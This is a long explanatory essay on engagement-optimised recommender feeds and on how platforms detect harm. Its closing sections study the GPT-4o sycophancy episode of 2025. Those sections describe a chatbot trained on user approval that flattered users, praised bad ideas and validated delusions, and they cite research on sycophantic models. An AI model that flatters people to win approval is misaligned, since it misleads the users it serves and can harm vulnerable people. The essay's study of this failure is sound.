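An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that almost everybody feels slightly better, or that six people in a hundred improve by a full standard deviation, which is a lot, while the other 94 notice no difference. In the second case, a company that looks only at the average might call the harm trivial even though it is serious for a few people.

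Deactivation experiments provide little evidence about ranking because they remove the feed along with photographs, messages and the hours spent on a phone. Experiments that change only the feed have found hardly any effect on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing from switching X's algorithm on or off. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale in short surveys inside the feed, and those who saw more reported about five points more. The survey at the end of the study found no significant difference in reported emotions.

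There is also evidence that a social network can make people unhappy without engagement ranking. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. Facebook had no News Feed for most of that period. The evidence suggested that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which people can do by looking up each other's profiles. A recommender that learns what holds people's attention may make this worse, but it can't have been the cause in 2005.

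### The dispute over teenagers

Rates of depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose sharply from the early 2010s. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media were a major cause. He points to the timing, to the larger rise among girls, who use social media more heavily than boys, and to similar rises in several other countries.

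The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, objected that most of the evidence shows only that time online and depression are correlated. Teenagers who are already depressed may spend more time online, and other things also changed in the 2010s. Researchers on her side often cite Orben and Przybylski (2019), who analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

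Haidt and his collaborators reply that "digital technology" covers television and computer games too, and that the association is stronger for girls and social media. This is a fair criticism of the 0.4% figure, although a stronger association still wouldn't show the direction of causation.

Haidt has another reply that is harder to test. If all of a girl's friends arrange their lives on Instagram, she may be miserable using it but lonelier if she quits. An experiment that takes one person off the platform would then find little benefit, even if everybody would be happier if the platform had never existed. The big deactivation trials studied individual adults. Trials that took whole schools or friendship groups off social media together could help to settle this.

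The dispute over teenagers is mostly about whether phones and social media harmed them. Even if Haidt is right that they did, we still wouldn't know how much of the harm came from ranking. His case includes lost sleep, less time with friends in person and constant interruptions as well as feeds, and a teenager can lie awake comparing herself with classmates even if her feed is strictly chronological.

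### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026, the Los Angeles jury that had heard Goodrow's evidence found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a "substantial factor" in harming the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her 3 million dollars in damages and recommended another 3 million as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reports that Meta's share was 4.2 million and Google's was 1.8 million.

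Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In California, a substantial factor is one that contributed more than trivially to the harm, even if it wasn't the main cause. Jurors in a civil case need only decide what is more likely than not. The verdict therefore means the jury found that these companies' carelessness probably contributed to one young woman's problems. It is not an estimate of how many other people they harmed.

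Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This might well be true of the general trend, but it doesn't contradict the verdict, because the jury didn't have to find that a single app was responsible. Small average effects don't contradict it either, because a product that hardly affects most people can still seriously harm someone who is unusually vulnerable to it.

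The verdict is also limited evidence about ranking. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds, which a chronological feed can also have. The jurors didn't have to decide whether she would have been better off with a differently ranked feed, and an experiment would be a better way to find out.

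The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). She also refused the companies a new trial, and their appeals were still open in late October. A second Los Angeles trial, on two other teenagers' claims, ended before opening statements when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November (CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). Two earlier test cases had ended in settlements or withdrawn claims. KGM's is still the only one of these individual cases to reach a verdict.

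Related cases involve much larger sums but add little evidence about ranking. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state a total of up to 18 billion dollars over ten years, and to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. In New Mexico it faces penalties of more than 940 million dollars for failing to protect young users from sexual exploitation, which is a different kind of harm, and a further penalty of 25 billion dollars over data privacy. Companies settle for many reasons besides guilt. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) cites sources close to Meta who said that it had settled the Los Angeles case for business reasons, and notes that settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. The August agreement may still prove to be a partial fix, although Meta continues to deny fault.

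### How much harm is well supported?

The mildest criticism of engagement ranking has the best evidence. On Twitter in 2023, engagement ranking showed people angrier and more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have, and people said they wanted those political posts less. Facebook's internal findings were similar. The experiments on X add good evidence that a feed can slightly shift opinions or feelings within weeks, but nobody has shown that such shifts last for years or explain much of the polarisation in any country.

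Mass radicalisation by YouTube looks unlikely on present evidence. Social media as a whole probably makes some people slightly less happy and a few much less happy. Researchers still dispute whether it caused the rise in teenage depression and how much ranking contributes to any of its effects on wellbeing. Shah's criticism was fair when he made it and is still mostly fair for wellbeing.

This limits which detection lags anyone can measure. Misleading thumbnails and the weight on angry reactions have start dates, and people eventually agreed about what had gone wrong. Teenage depression has no agreed cause. If Haidt is right, researchers have spent more than ten years without reaching agreement on a serious harm. If Odgers is right, social media has received much of the blame for a problem it mostly didn't cause, and counting those ten years as slow detection would repeat that mistake.

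## Why can years pass between the first signs and a repair?

Zunger proposed a remedy for YouTube's borderline videos at least two years before the company adopted it. In 2019 Facebook's researchers linked the angry-face reaction to misinformation, but the company kept rewarding it until the autumn of 2020. Greed may partly explain such delays, but even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could take years to repair these faults, because its main metrics can improve while the product gets worse.

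### When the metric improves and the product doesn't

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants to make people happy but sees only how long they stay. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

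In the model, a user keeps scrolling either because she has thought about it and wants more, or because the last item set off an impulse to see the next one before she had time to think. Only her considered judgment counts towards how much good the session did her.

In a simplified version, suppose that each item is worth 2 to a user who could be doing something else worth 3. Every item leaves her 1 worse off, but after each one she continues on impulse with probability 0.9. On average she sees $1/(1-0.9)=10$ items and loses 10. If the items were less gripping and the probability were 0.5, she would see 2 on average and lose 2. A company that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users will choose the more gripping items, even though her loss from them is five times as large.

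This example starts after she has opened the app. In the full model she decides whether to open it by reflection, and she stays away if she expects to lose by it, so the feed has to offer her something. While she visits, her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that she still wants more after an item, $p$ is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, $v$ is the average value of an item she wants, and $W$ is the value of her best alternative. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, and she gives up $W$ for each one she consumes. The table uses made-up values of 5 for $v$ and 3 for $W$.

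| Feed | Items she wants | Further items seen on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 0, because she stays away | 0 (−1 if she visited) |

Feeds A and B produce sessions of the same length, though A gives the user four times as much benefit. An engineer who turns B into C will see sessions grow by 10% and think the change has worked. A further change in the same direction produces D, and the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the strength of the impulse varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

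The paper is theoretical, and it assumes users who are better than most people at forecasting how an evening online will turn out. Real users also open apps out of habit, which would make them slower to quit. The model still shows how a well-meaning company can notice a fault later than its users do. The woman in the table knows she stays too long, and Shlegeris's argument relies on people like her. But unless the company collects some other kind of evidence, it learns nothing from her until she leaves.

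Facebook had signs of the problem by 2018, when Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes him. The review grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and many of those present had seen the same conflict between engagement and quality in their own companies' data.

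### Tests that end too soon

According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test for one or two weeks. They may judge a team's work over a longer period, typically six to twelve months, by keeping a holdout group of users who don't get the new features.

Two weeks is too short to catch a fault that drives people away slowly. Suppose a change immediately makes everyone use an app 1% more, but makes one user in a thousand quit each week. After two weeks, total use is up by 0.8% and the change looks like a success. The gain is gone by the tenth week, and after a year total use is down by about 4%.

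Something similar happened at Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the terms that mark down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, and by most measures they were more active. After two years they were less active. At YouTube, the demotion of tabloid videos that Goodrow credits with raising watch time had lowered it by 0.5% after three weeks. A manager who had stopped either experiment early would have concluded that the worse ranking was better. This delays noticing, and it can also delay repair, because a good repair may look like a mistake for its first month. (OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT update was misleading too.)

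Google found a way to measure slow effects in its search advertising. People who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, and those who see good ones become more willing to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why simply running a test for longer doesn't reveal this learning. The number of ads on the page also affects clicks directly, and that effect varies with the seasons and with other changes to the site, often by more than the effect of the learning.

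Their solution was to show one group new ads and another group the old ads for about three months, then show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned during the three months. To track the learning as it happened, they also showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of people each day. These people had seen the old ads nearly all the time, so comparing them with the group that had been seeing the new ads all along showed how much that group's habits had changed by that day.

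The effects were strong on smartphones. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. Although this is Google's account of its own success and concerns ads rather than a feed, it is a good example of a company finding and fixing a fault that its ordinary tests might have encouraged. The work was slow and expensive. Each three-month study supplied one data point for the model of long-term effects, so the researchers had "extremely small data at Google".

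In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan reports that a long Facebook test found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Instagram's engineers found that clicks on notifications can also be misleading. They used a model to send a daily digest to the people most likely to click on it, and the click rate rose significantly. But many of those people used Instagram so much that they would have seen the stories anyway, so the company could send them fewer notifications without their missing much (Meta, 2022).

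Companies can't test every change for a year. Facebook and similar platforms run thousands of A/B tests a day, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. If a user grows tired of an app over six months and deletes it, she has been through many small changes, and the company can't tell which of them drove her away. A year-long test with a holdout group can show that the changes did harm in total, but the company still has to find out which one was responsible.

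Long tests can also make engagement ranking look better. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election experiment, users with a chronological feed spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook over three months. The experiments differed, but both suggest that people lose interest in a chronological feed gradually. A long test of how much people use a product will reveal only the faults that eventually make them use it less.

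### Harm with no comparison group

Some harms affect both groups in an A/B test equally. Suppose a company shows a false rumour about vaccines to half its users in a city, and measles breaks out. The infection spreads to the other half and to people without accounts. If the company compares the two groups, it may find similar rates of illness and conclude that the rumour was harmless.

Narayanan thinks this kind of harm is impossible to measure even in theory, because an experiment on users assumes that what happens to one person doesn't depend on how the company treats another. Even a test lasting several years wouldn't help, since a feed that damages democracy damages it for the comparison group too. Google's advertising experiments had a milder form of this problem. Like Facebook's tests before MSI, they couldn't capture how advertisers and publishers would respond.

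A company can sometimes measure a feed's effect on whole communities by changing the ranking in some cities, leaving it alone in others, and comparing the two groups. Braghieri and colleagues made a similar comparison among American colleges, which was possible because Facebook reached them at different times. But the method works only when the harm stays mostly inside the city or college. It can't show what a feed did to a national election, because there is no equivalent country to compare.

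Thinly spread harm is hard to detect even with a proper comparison group. As a rule of thumb, an experiment that should detect a real effect four times out of five needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The shift in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found on X was 0.12, which takes about 1,100 people per group. An effect of 0.02 takes 40,000. Even so small an average could conceal serious harm to two users in a hundred, or 20 million people on a platform with a billion. The workshop's participants had found that ranking changes can alter how often people report an experience such as harassment, but seldom shift wellbeing or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

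The main delay here is in attribution. Everyone can see the outbreak, and many will blame the feed, but neither they nor the company can easily show that the feed caused it. This also delays acceptance, as in the dispute over teenagers.

### What outsiders can't see

A company's critics have less evidence than its engineers do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that studying a recommender in use is difficult without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the findings might embarrass them. In March 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platforms had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

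Outsiders can sometimes infer what a company did from the visible effects, but this takes time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), by researchers in Warsaw and California, concludes that Facebook's ranking made news less visible over those years, and that low-quality sources lost the most. The researchers had to rule out that publishers had posted less news, that Facebook had lost users, and that people had become less interested in news. The paper appeared about four years after the decline began. An engineer with access to the ranking code could have settled the question much sooner.

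Outsiders have just as much trouble checking a repair. Haugen's documents show that Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second attempt may also have backfired by favouring divisive posts even more. He couldn't find out because few of the leaked documents date from after that change.

Researchers have some ways around the problem. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange feeds without X's help. Collis and colleagues "stumbled upon" a holdout group at Facebook that let them study the effects of advertising over nine years. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives approved researchers the right to request data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public.

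Data alone may not be enough, because researchers don't agree on how to show that a system has manipulated anyone. Carroll and colleagues examine four possible criteria for a definition: whether the system's training rewards it for influencing people, whether the system does so as part of something like a plan, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them.

Suppose a man who used to watch cooking videos now watches two hours of angry political ones a day. His recommender is optimized for longer sessions, which could have led it to change his interests, but it may have responded to a change that was already happening. To establish harm, researchers need to know how he would have changed without the recommender. Comparing him with his former self isn't enough, because people's interests change anyway, often for the better. Asking him whether the feed influenced him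 may prompt him to say yes.

Suspecting a fault isn't enough to get it repaired. Without agreed evidence, outsiders take longer to trace the fault to its cause, and a company that doesn't want to accept it can honestly say that nobody has proved it.

### Repairs that cost something

Facebook's removal of points for angry reactions had no measurable effect on activity, but other repairs have reduced it. Facebook surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that users were more likely to rate posts with higher reach as bad. It then trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts predicted to be bad. According to Narayanan, the first version worked but made people open the app less often, so Facebook replaced it with a weaker one.

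In a separate essay on ranking, Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, from what he calls sensitive ones, such as abuse, nudity and extremely partisan politics. Both get high engagement. But low-quality posts disappoint people and make them less likely to come back, so demoting them usually helps the company in the long run. Demoting sensitive posts often drives users away, because many people like them. This distinction helps explain why YouTube and Facebook acted on clickbait sooner than on borderline videos and quarrels. Cunningham writes that companies still demote sensitive posts, partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, regulators and journalists object to them.

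Engineers may also resist on principle. Cunningham says some regard engagement as proof of what people want, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues criticise, and see any judgment of quality as paternalism. Predicting clicks is also a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, whereas nobody can say exactly when a quality score is correct.

Political caution adds to the delay. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for letting people judge which topics were "trending", it shut down many projects that depended on human judgment. In 2020 the company told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk about users' preferences instead. Platforms therefore often demote a pattern of sharing that is common among hateful or false posts, even though demoting the posts themselves would be more accurate. This caution mostly slows acceptance and repair, but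 it could also slow attribution if staff learn to describe every fault in terms of users' preferences.

Users put less pressure on a company if leaving would cut them off from their friends. Suppose an app makes each of thirty classmates 5 points a week worse off than if it didn't exist, but anyone who quits alone ends up 8 points worse off. All thirty would gain if they quit together, but nobody quits, so they look like loyal customers to the company.

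Economists call this a collective trap. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of one among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, students wanted money to deactivate their accounts while others stayed, but they would have paid for everyone at their university, themselves included, to deactivate. Haidt makes a similar argument about teenage girls on Instagram.

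The students were judging the platforms as a whole, so the result doesn't show that ranking was at fault, but it weakens the idea that a company will repair whatever its customers dislike. It also shows a gap in the reassuring part of Kleinberg's model, in which people leave once a product does them more harm than good. People in a trap may notice the harm, blame the right company and still come back every day.

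### What platforms learn from surveys and return visits

Cunningham argues that platform leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a lot of engagement to improve it. Teams aim for short-term engagement mainly because it is easier to measure. If he is right, a company has a strong reason to fix any fault that gradually drives people away, even if they don't complain. Facebook's two-year experiment and Google's cut in mobile ads show that long-term measurements can support such repairs.

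Surveys can provide information that behaviour doesn't. A person who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a survey can ask which. A small minority of users often produces most of the engagement, but surveys also reach people who rarely click on anything. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. Several train models to predict how everyone else would answer, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

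More recent work has come from Meta. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company now uses large surveys to learn whether its short videos match people's interests, and claims significant improvements in recommendation quality. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested a different question, asking users of a large social media platform in 18 countries how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The survey appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and collected 63,708 answers.

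The answers were a better predictor of whether someone would come back the next day than engagement or asking whether the video was worth their time. When the platform used a model of these answers in its ranking, retention and engagement rose and people saw fewer low-quality posts. The researchers work for Meta, but their result is evidence against the idea that any improvement in quality must lose a company users.

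It is less clear how much this shortens the delays. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably keener on those alternatives than most companies are. Surveys also miss faults that people can't see. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time, and that companies have been disappointed to find users fairly positive about posts the companies consider harmful.

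Retention has the same weakness as a measure of what people would endorse. Someone asked how likely she is to return is being asked to predict her behaviour, and a smoker could truthfully say she is very likely to buy another packet. Bakhshi and colleagues compared this question with others, including "Was this video worth your time?", which comes closer to asking what people would endorse. They favoured the question about returning because it better predicted whether people would come back.

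## How was ChatGPT's flattery found, and what had testing missed?

OpenAI also pays attention to how often people come back. In April 2025 it tested several new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. People who tried one of them preferred its answers and returned more often, so the company released that version on 24 and 25 April. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

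ChatGPT's flattery is the best-documented case of feedback exploitation in a language model that the public was using. OpenAI published two explanations, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on the New York Times's interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees. The case only partly fits Shlegeris's expectation. The public found the system's fault obvious, but GPT-4o also had a milder habit of flattery that lasted much longer and that many users enjoyed.

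### Researchers had already measured it

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that training could produce "sycophant" models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update uses her phrase to define the problem.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, measured sycophancy in 2022. They gave language models a short biography of an imaginary user, including the user's politics, and then a question on which people disagree. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would want to hear, and RLHF didn't remove this tendency.

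In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots, two of them OpenAI's, on tasks closer to ordinary use. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers also found a likely cause. Human judges, and reward models trained on human judgments, sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake above one that corrected it.

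OpenAI knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out during the episode. But the company had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass before release.

### How the update changed the rewards

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. The company says its main signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the April changes weakened that signal's influence. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

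A small example shows how this could happen. The numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the chatbot can answer frankly or flatter him. The main signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 lower than the frank one, but the signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 1 higher. If the ratings signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

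$$(1-w)(-0.5)+w(1)=1.5w-0.5$$

Suppose the model flattered 20% of such users before this training. The idealised formula for RLHF given earlier, with $\beta=5$, then produces these results:

| Weight on users' ratings | Advantage of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 2% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 29% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 65% |

When a signal that favours flattery has a weight of 20%, flattery is still less common after training than before. An engineer might add one such signal, find the result acceptable, and add a second. Together the two would take 40% of the weight away from the main signal, and training would then make flattery more common.

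OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The employees whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed said more definitely that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new ratings signal, which would be the most direct check. OpenAI was less sure about the role of ChatGPT's memory feature. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

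### What the tests could detect

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus questions on subjects such as health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Favourable |
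| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly "off" |

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured the same kind of reaction that had helped to train the model. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering people will do well on any test that counts thumbs-up ratings. The test could show that people liked the answers, but not whether the praise in them was deserved.

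The expert testers had independent evidence. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too prone to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, some were more worried about tone and style, and some thought the model felt slightly off.

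If the newspaper's account is right, staff had identified the fault by name before any customer complained. On either account, someone at OpenAI had noticed a problem before the launch, and the company went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it. Similarly, YouTube's managers rejected Zunger's warning years before they acted on borderline videos.

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that new models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. A company that held back every model that made a tester uneasy would release very few. But a sycophancy test could have given managers a measurement of the problem testers sensed, which they could have weighed against the A/B results. OpenAI was still developing such tests about three years after Anthropic had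 developed one.

### Why the public noticed

Users in the A/B test liked the new version, but a few days later the public was ridiculing it. One reason for the difference is that people usually judge a chatbot one answer at a time, and someone who enjoys the first compliment may find the fiftieth tiresome. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

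The number of users mattered too. OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part in the test, but suppose 50,000 did and one in ten thousand found the flattery appalling. Those five people would not have visibly changed the averages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that April, so the same proportion of them would be 50,000 people, any of whom could post a screenshot.

Screenshots also made the flattery less convincing. Someone who is told her business plan is brilliant may well believe it until she sees that ChatGPT has told other people the same thing. People in an A/B test normally see only their own conversations, so they have little chance to discover that the praise is indiscriminate.

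The complaints spread quickly. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, listed some of the top Reddit posts from the previous twelve hours, including one by a user whom the model had called a prophet within six messages. VentureBeat reported that well-known people in the industry also complained, including Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023.

Many users were deliberately trying to make the model look silly. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that he might be closer than he realised. People who ask such questions usually suspect the flattery already and want to see how far it goes. Their tests somewhat support Shlegeris's argument, because a large public will include people who test a product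 for fun. They are weaker evidence that someone sincerely asking for advice would notice the flattery.

Users noticed the flattery but couldn't tell what had caused it, and at first OpenAI's staff weren't sure either. One employee, Aidan McLaughlin, blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation. OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the two versions, and the old one did tell the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it publicly traced the problem to the training rewards.

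That was eight days after the rollout began. Facebook took about ten months to trace its users' complaints to MSI, even though it had the relevant data. OpenAI had an easier task because the fault appeared suddenly, right after an update, so its engineers had only a few recent changes to examine.

### The version OpenAI restored

The withdrawal removed the most extreme flattery, but much remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late-March version that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had blamed more than one update that Sunday, when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it.

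Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI research group at Stanford, had told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

The March version had already produced warning signs. That month, Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The emails didn't look like complaints, but Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

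The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences. According to a passage reproduced on ziyunli's blog, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning, but users loved them, so engineers kept relying on the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

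This helps explain why the flattery outlasted the update. OpenAI's post-mortem described the thumbs ratings as an addition in April, but users' head-to-head choices had shaped the model from the start, so removing the ratings would leave that older influence in place. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without those choices.

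The milder flattery may have done more harm than the version people mocked, because people used it for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the Times found nearly fifty cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These counts can't show how often the chatbot was the cause. People already in a crisis also turn to chatbots, and GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for much of this time, so it would probably feature in most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

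OpenAI had little chance of noticing such cases in the spring. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of 800 million. An A/B test with 10,000 participants would include only about seven such users, and some of them might give the flattering answers a thumbs-up.

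In an earlier study, from late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This suggests that heavy use is an unreliable sign that users are satisfied. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse, because lonely or unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

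### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it, and withdrew GPT-4o. This time many of the complaints came from people who missed the old model's warmth. Platformer called the backlash one of the main events of a tumultuous week for the company. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The protest shows that many people were attached to GPT-4o, the sycophantic model, but it doesn't measure the demand for sycophancy, because users had other reasons to object. Adam Newgas, writing on LessWrong, thought it was basically right that people were demanding their flattery back, but he also blamed a botched launch that left users with lower limits and what seemed to be stupider models. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed time to move their work to the new model, while others preferred GPT-4o's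 conversational style.

Competition also worked against the repair. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he circulated a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT, and Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that he wanted the company to make better use of user signals. Such signals can improve a chatbot in many ways, but OpenAI had blamed them for the flattery in the spring.

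OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI said publicly that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is a poor guide to how many people liked the model, because by then users had to pay at least 20 dollars a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. In private, officials also said they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima.

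More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own copies of the model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents.

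These users make it harder to call GPT-4o's warmth an exploit, since Estrella has had months to think about what he got from it and endorses it. But someone who has come to believe he lives in a simulation may endorse what he got just as firmly until he recovers. Altman said in October that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". The same trained habit can please some users and harm others, and an average of users' ratings would hide the harmed group.

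### Did users catch the fault, or only a crude version of it?

On the optimistic view, mass use worked as a safety test in the April episode. OpenAI's own evaluations missed the fault, but the public found it immediately and the company reversed the update within days. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B results were good. A single notorious failure made a company take a known risk more seriously, roughly as Shlegeris had predicted.

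Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, remarked that week that people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was so bad at being a sycophant. He expected later systems to flatter people more skilfully. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quotes a similar prediction by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that when models that try to fool us are smarter, "we will not stay so fortunate".

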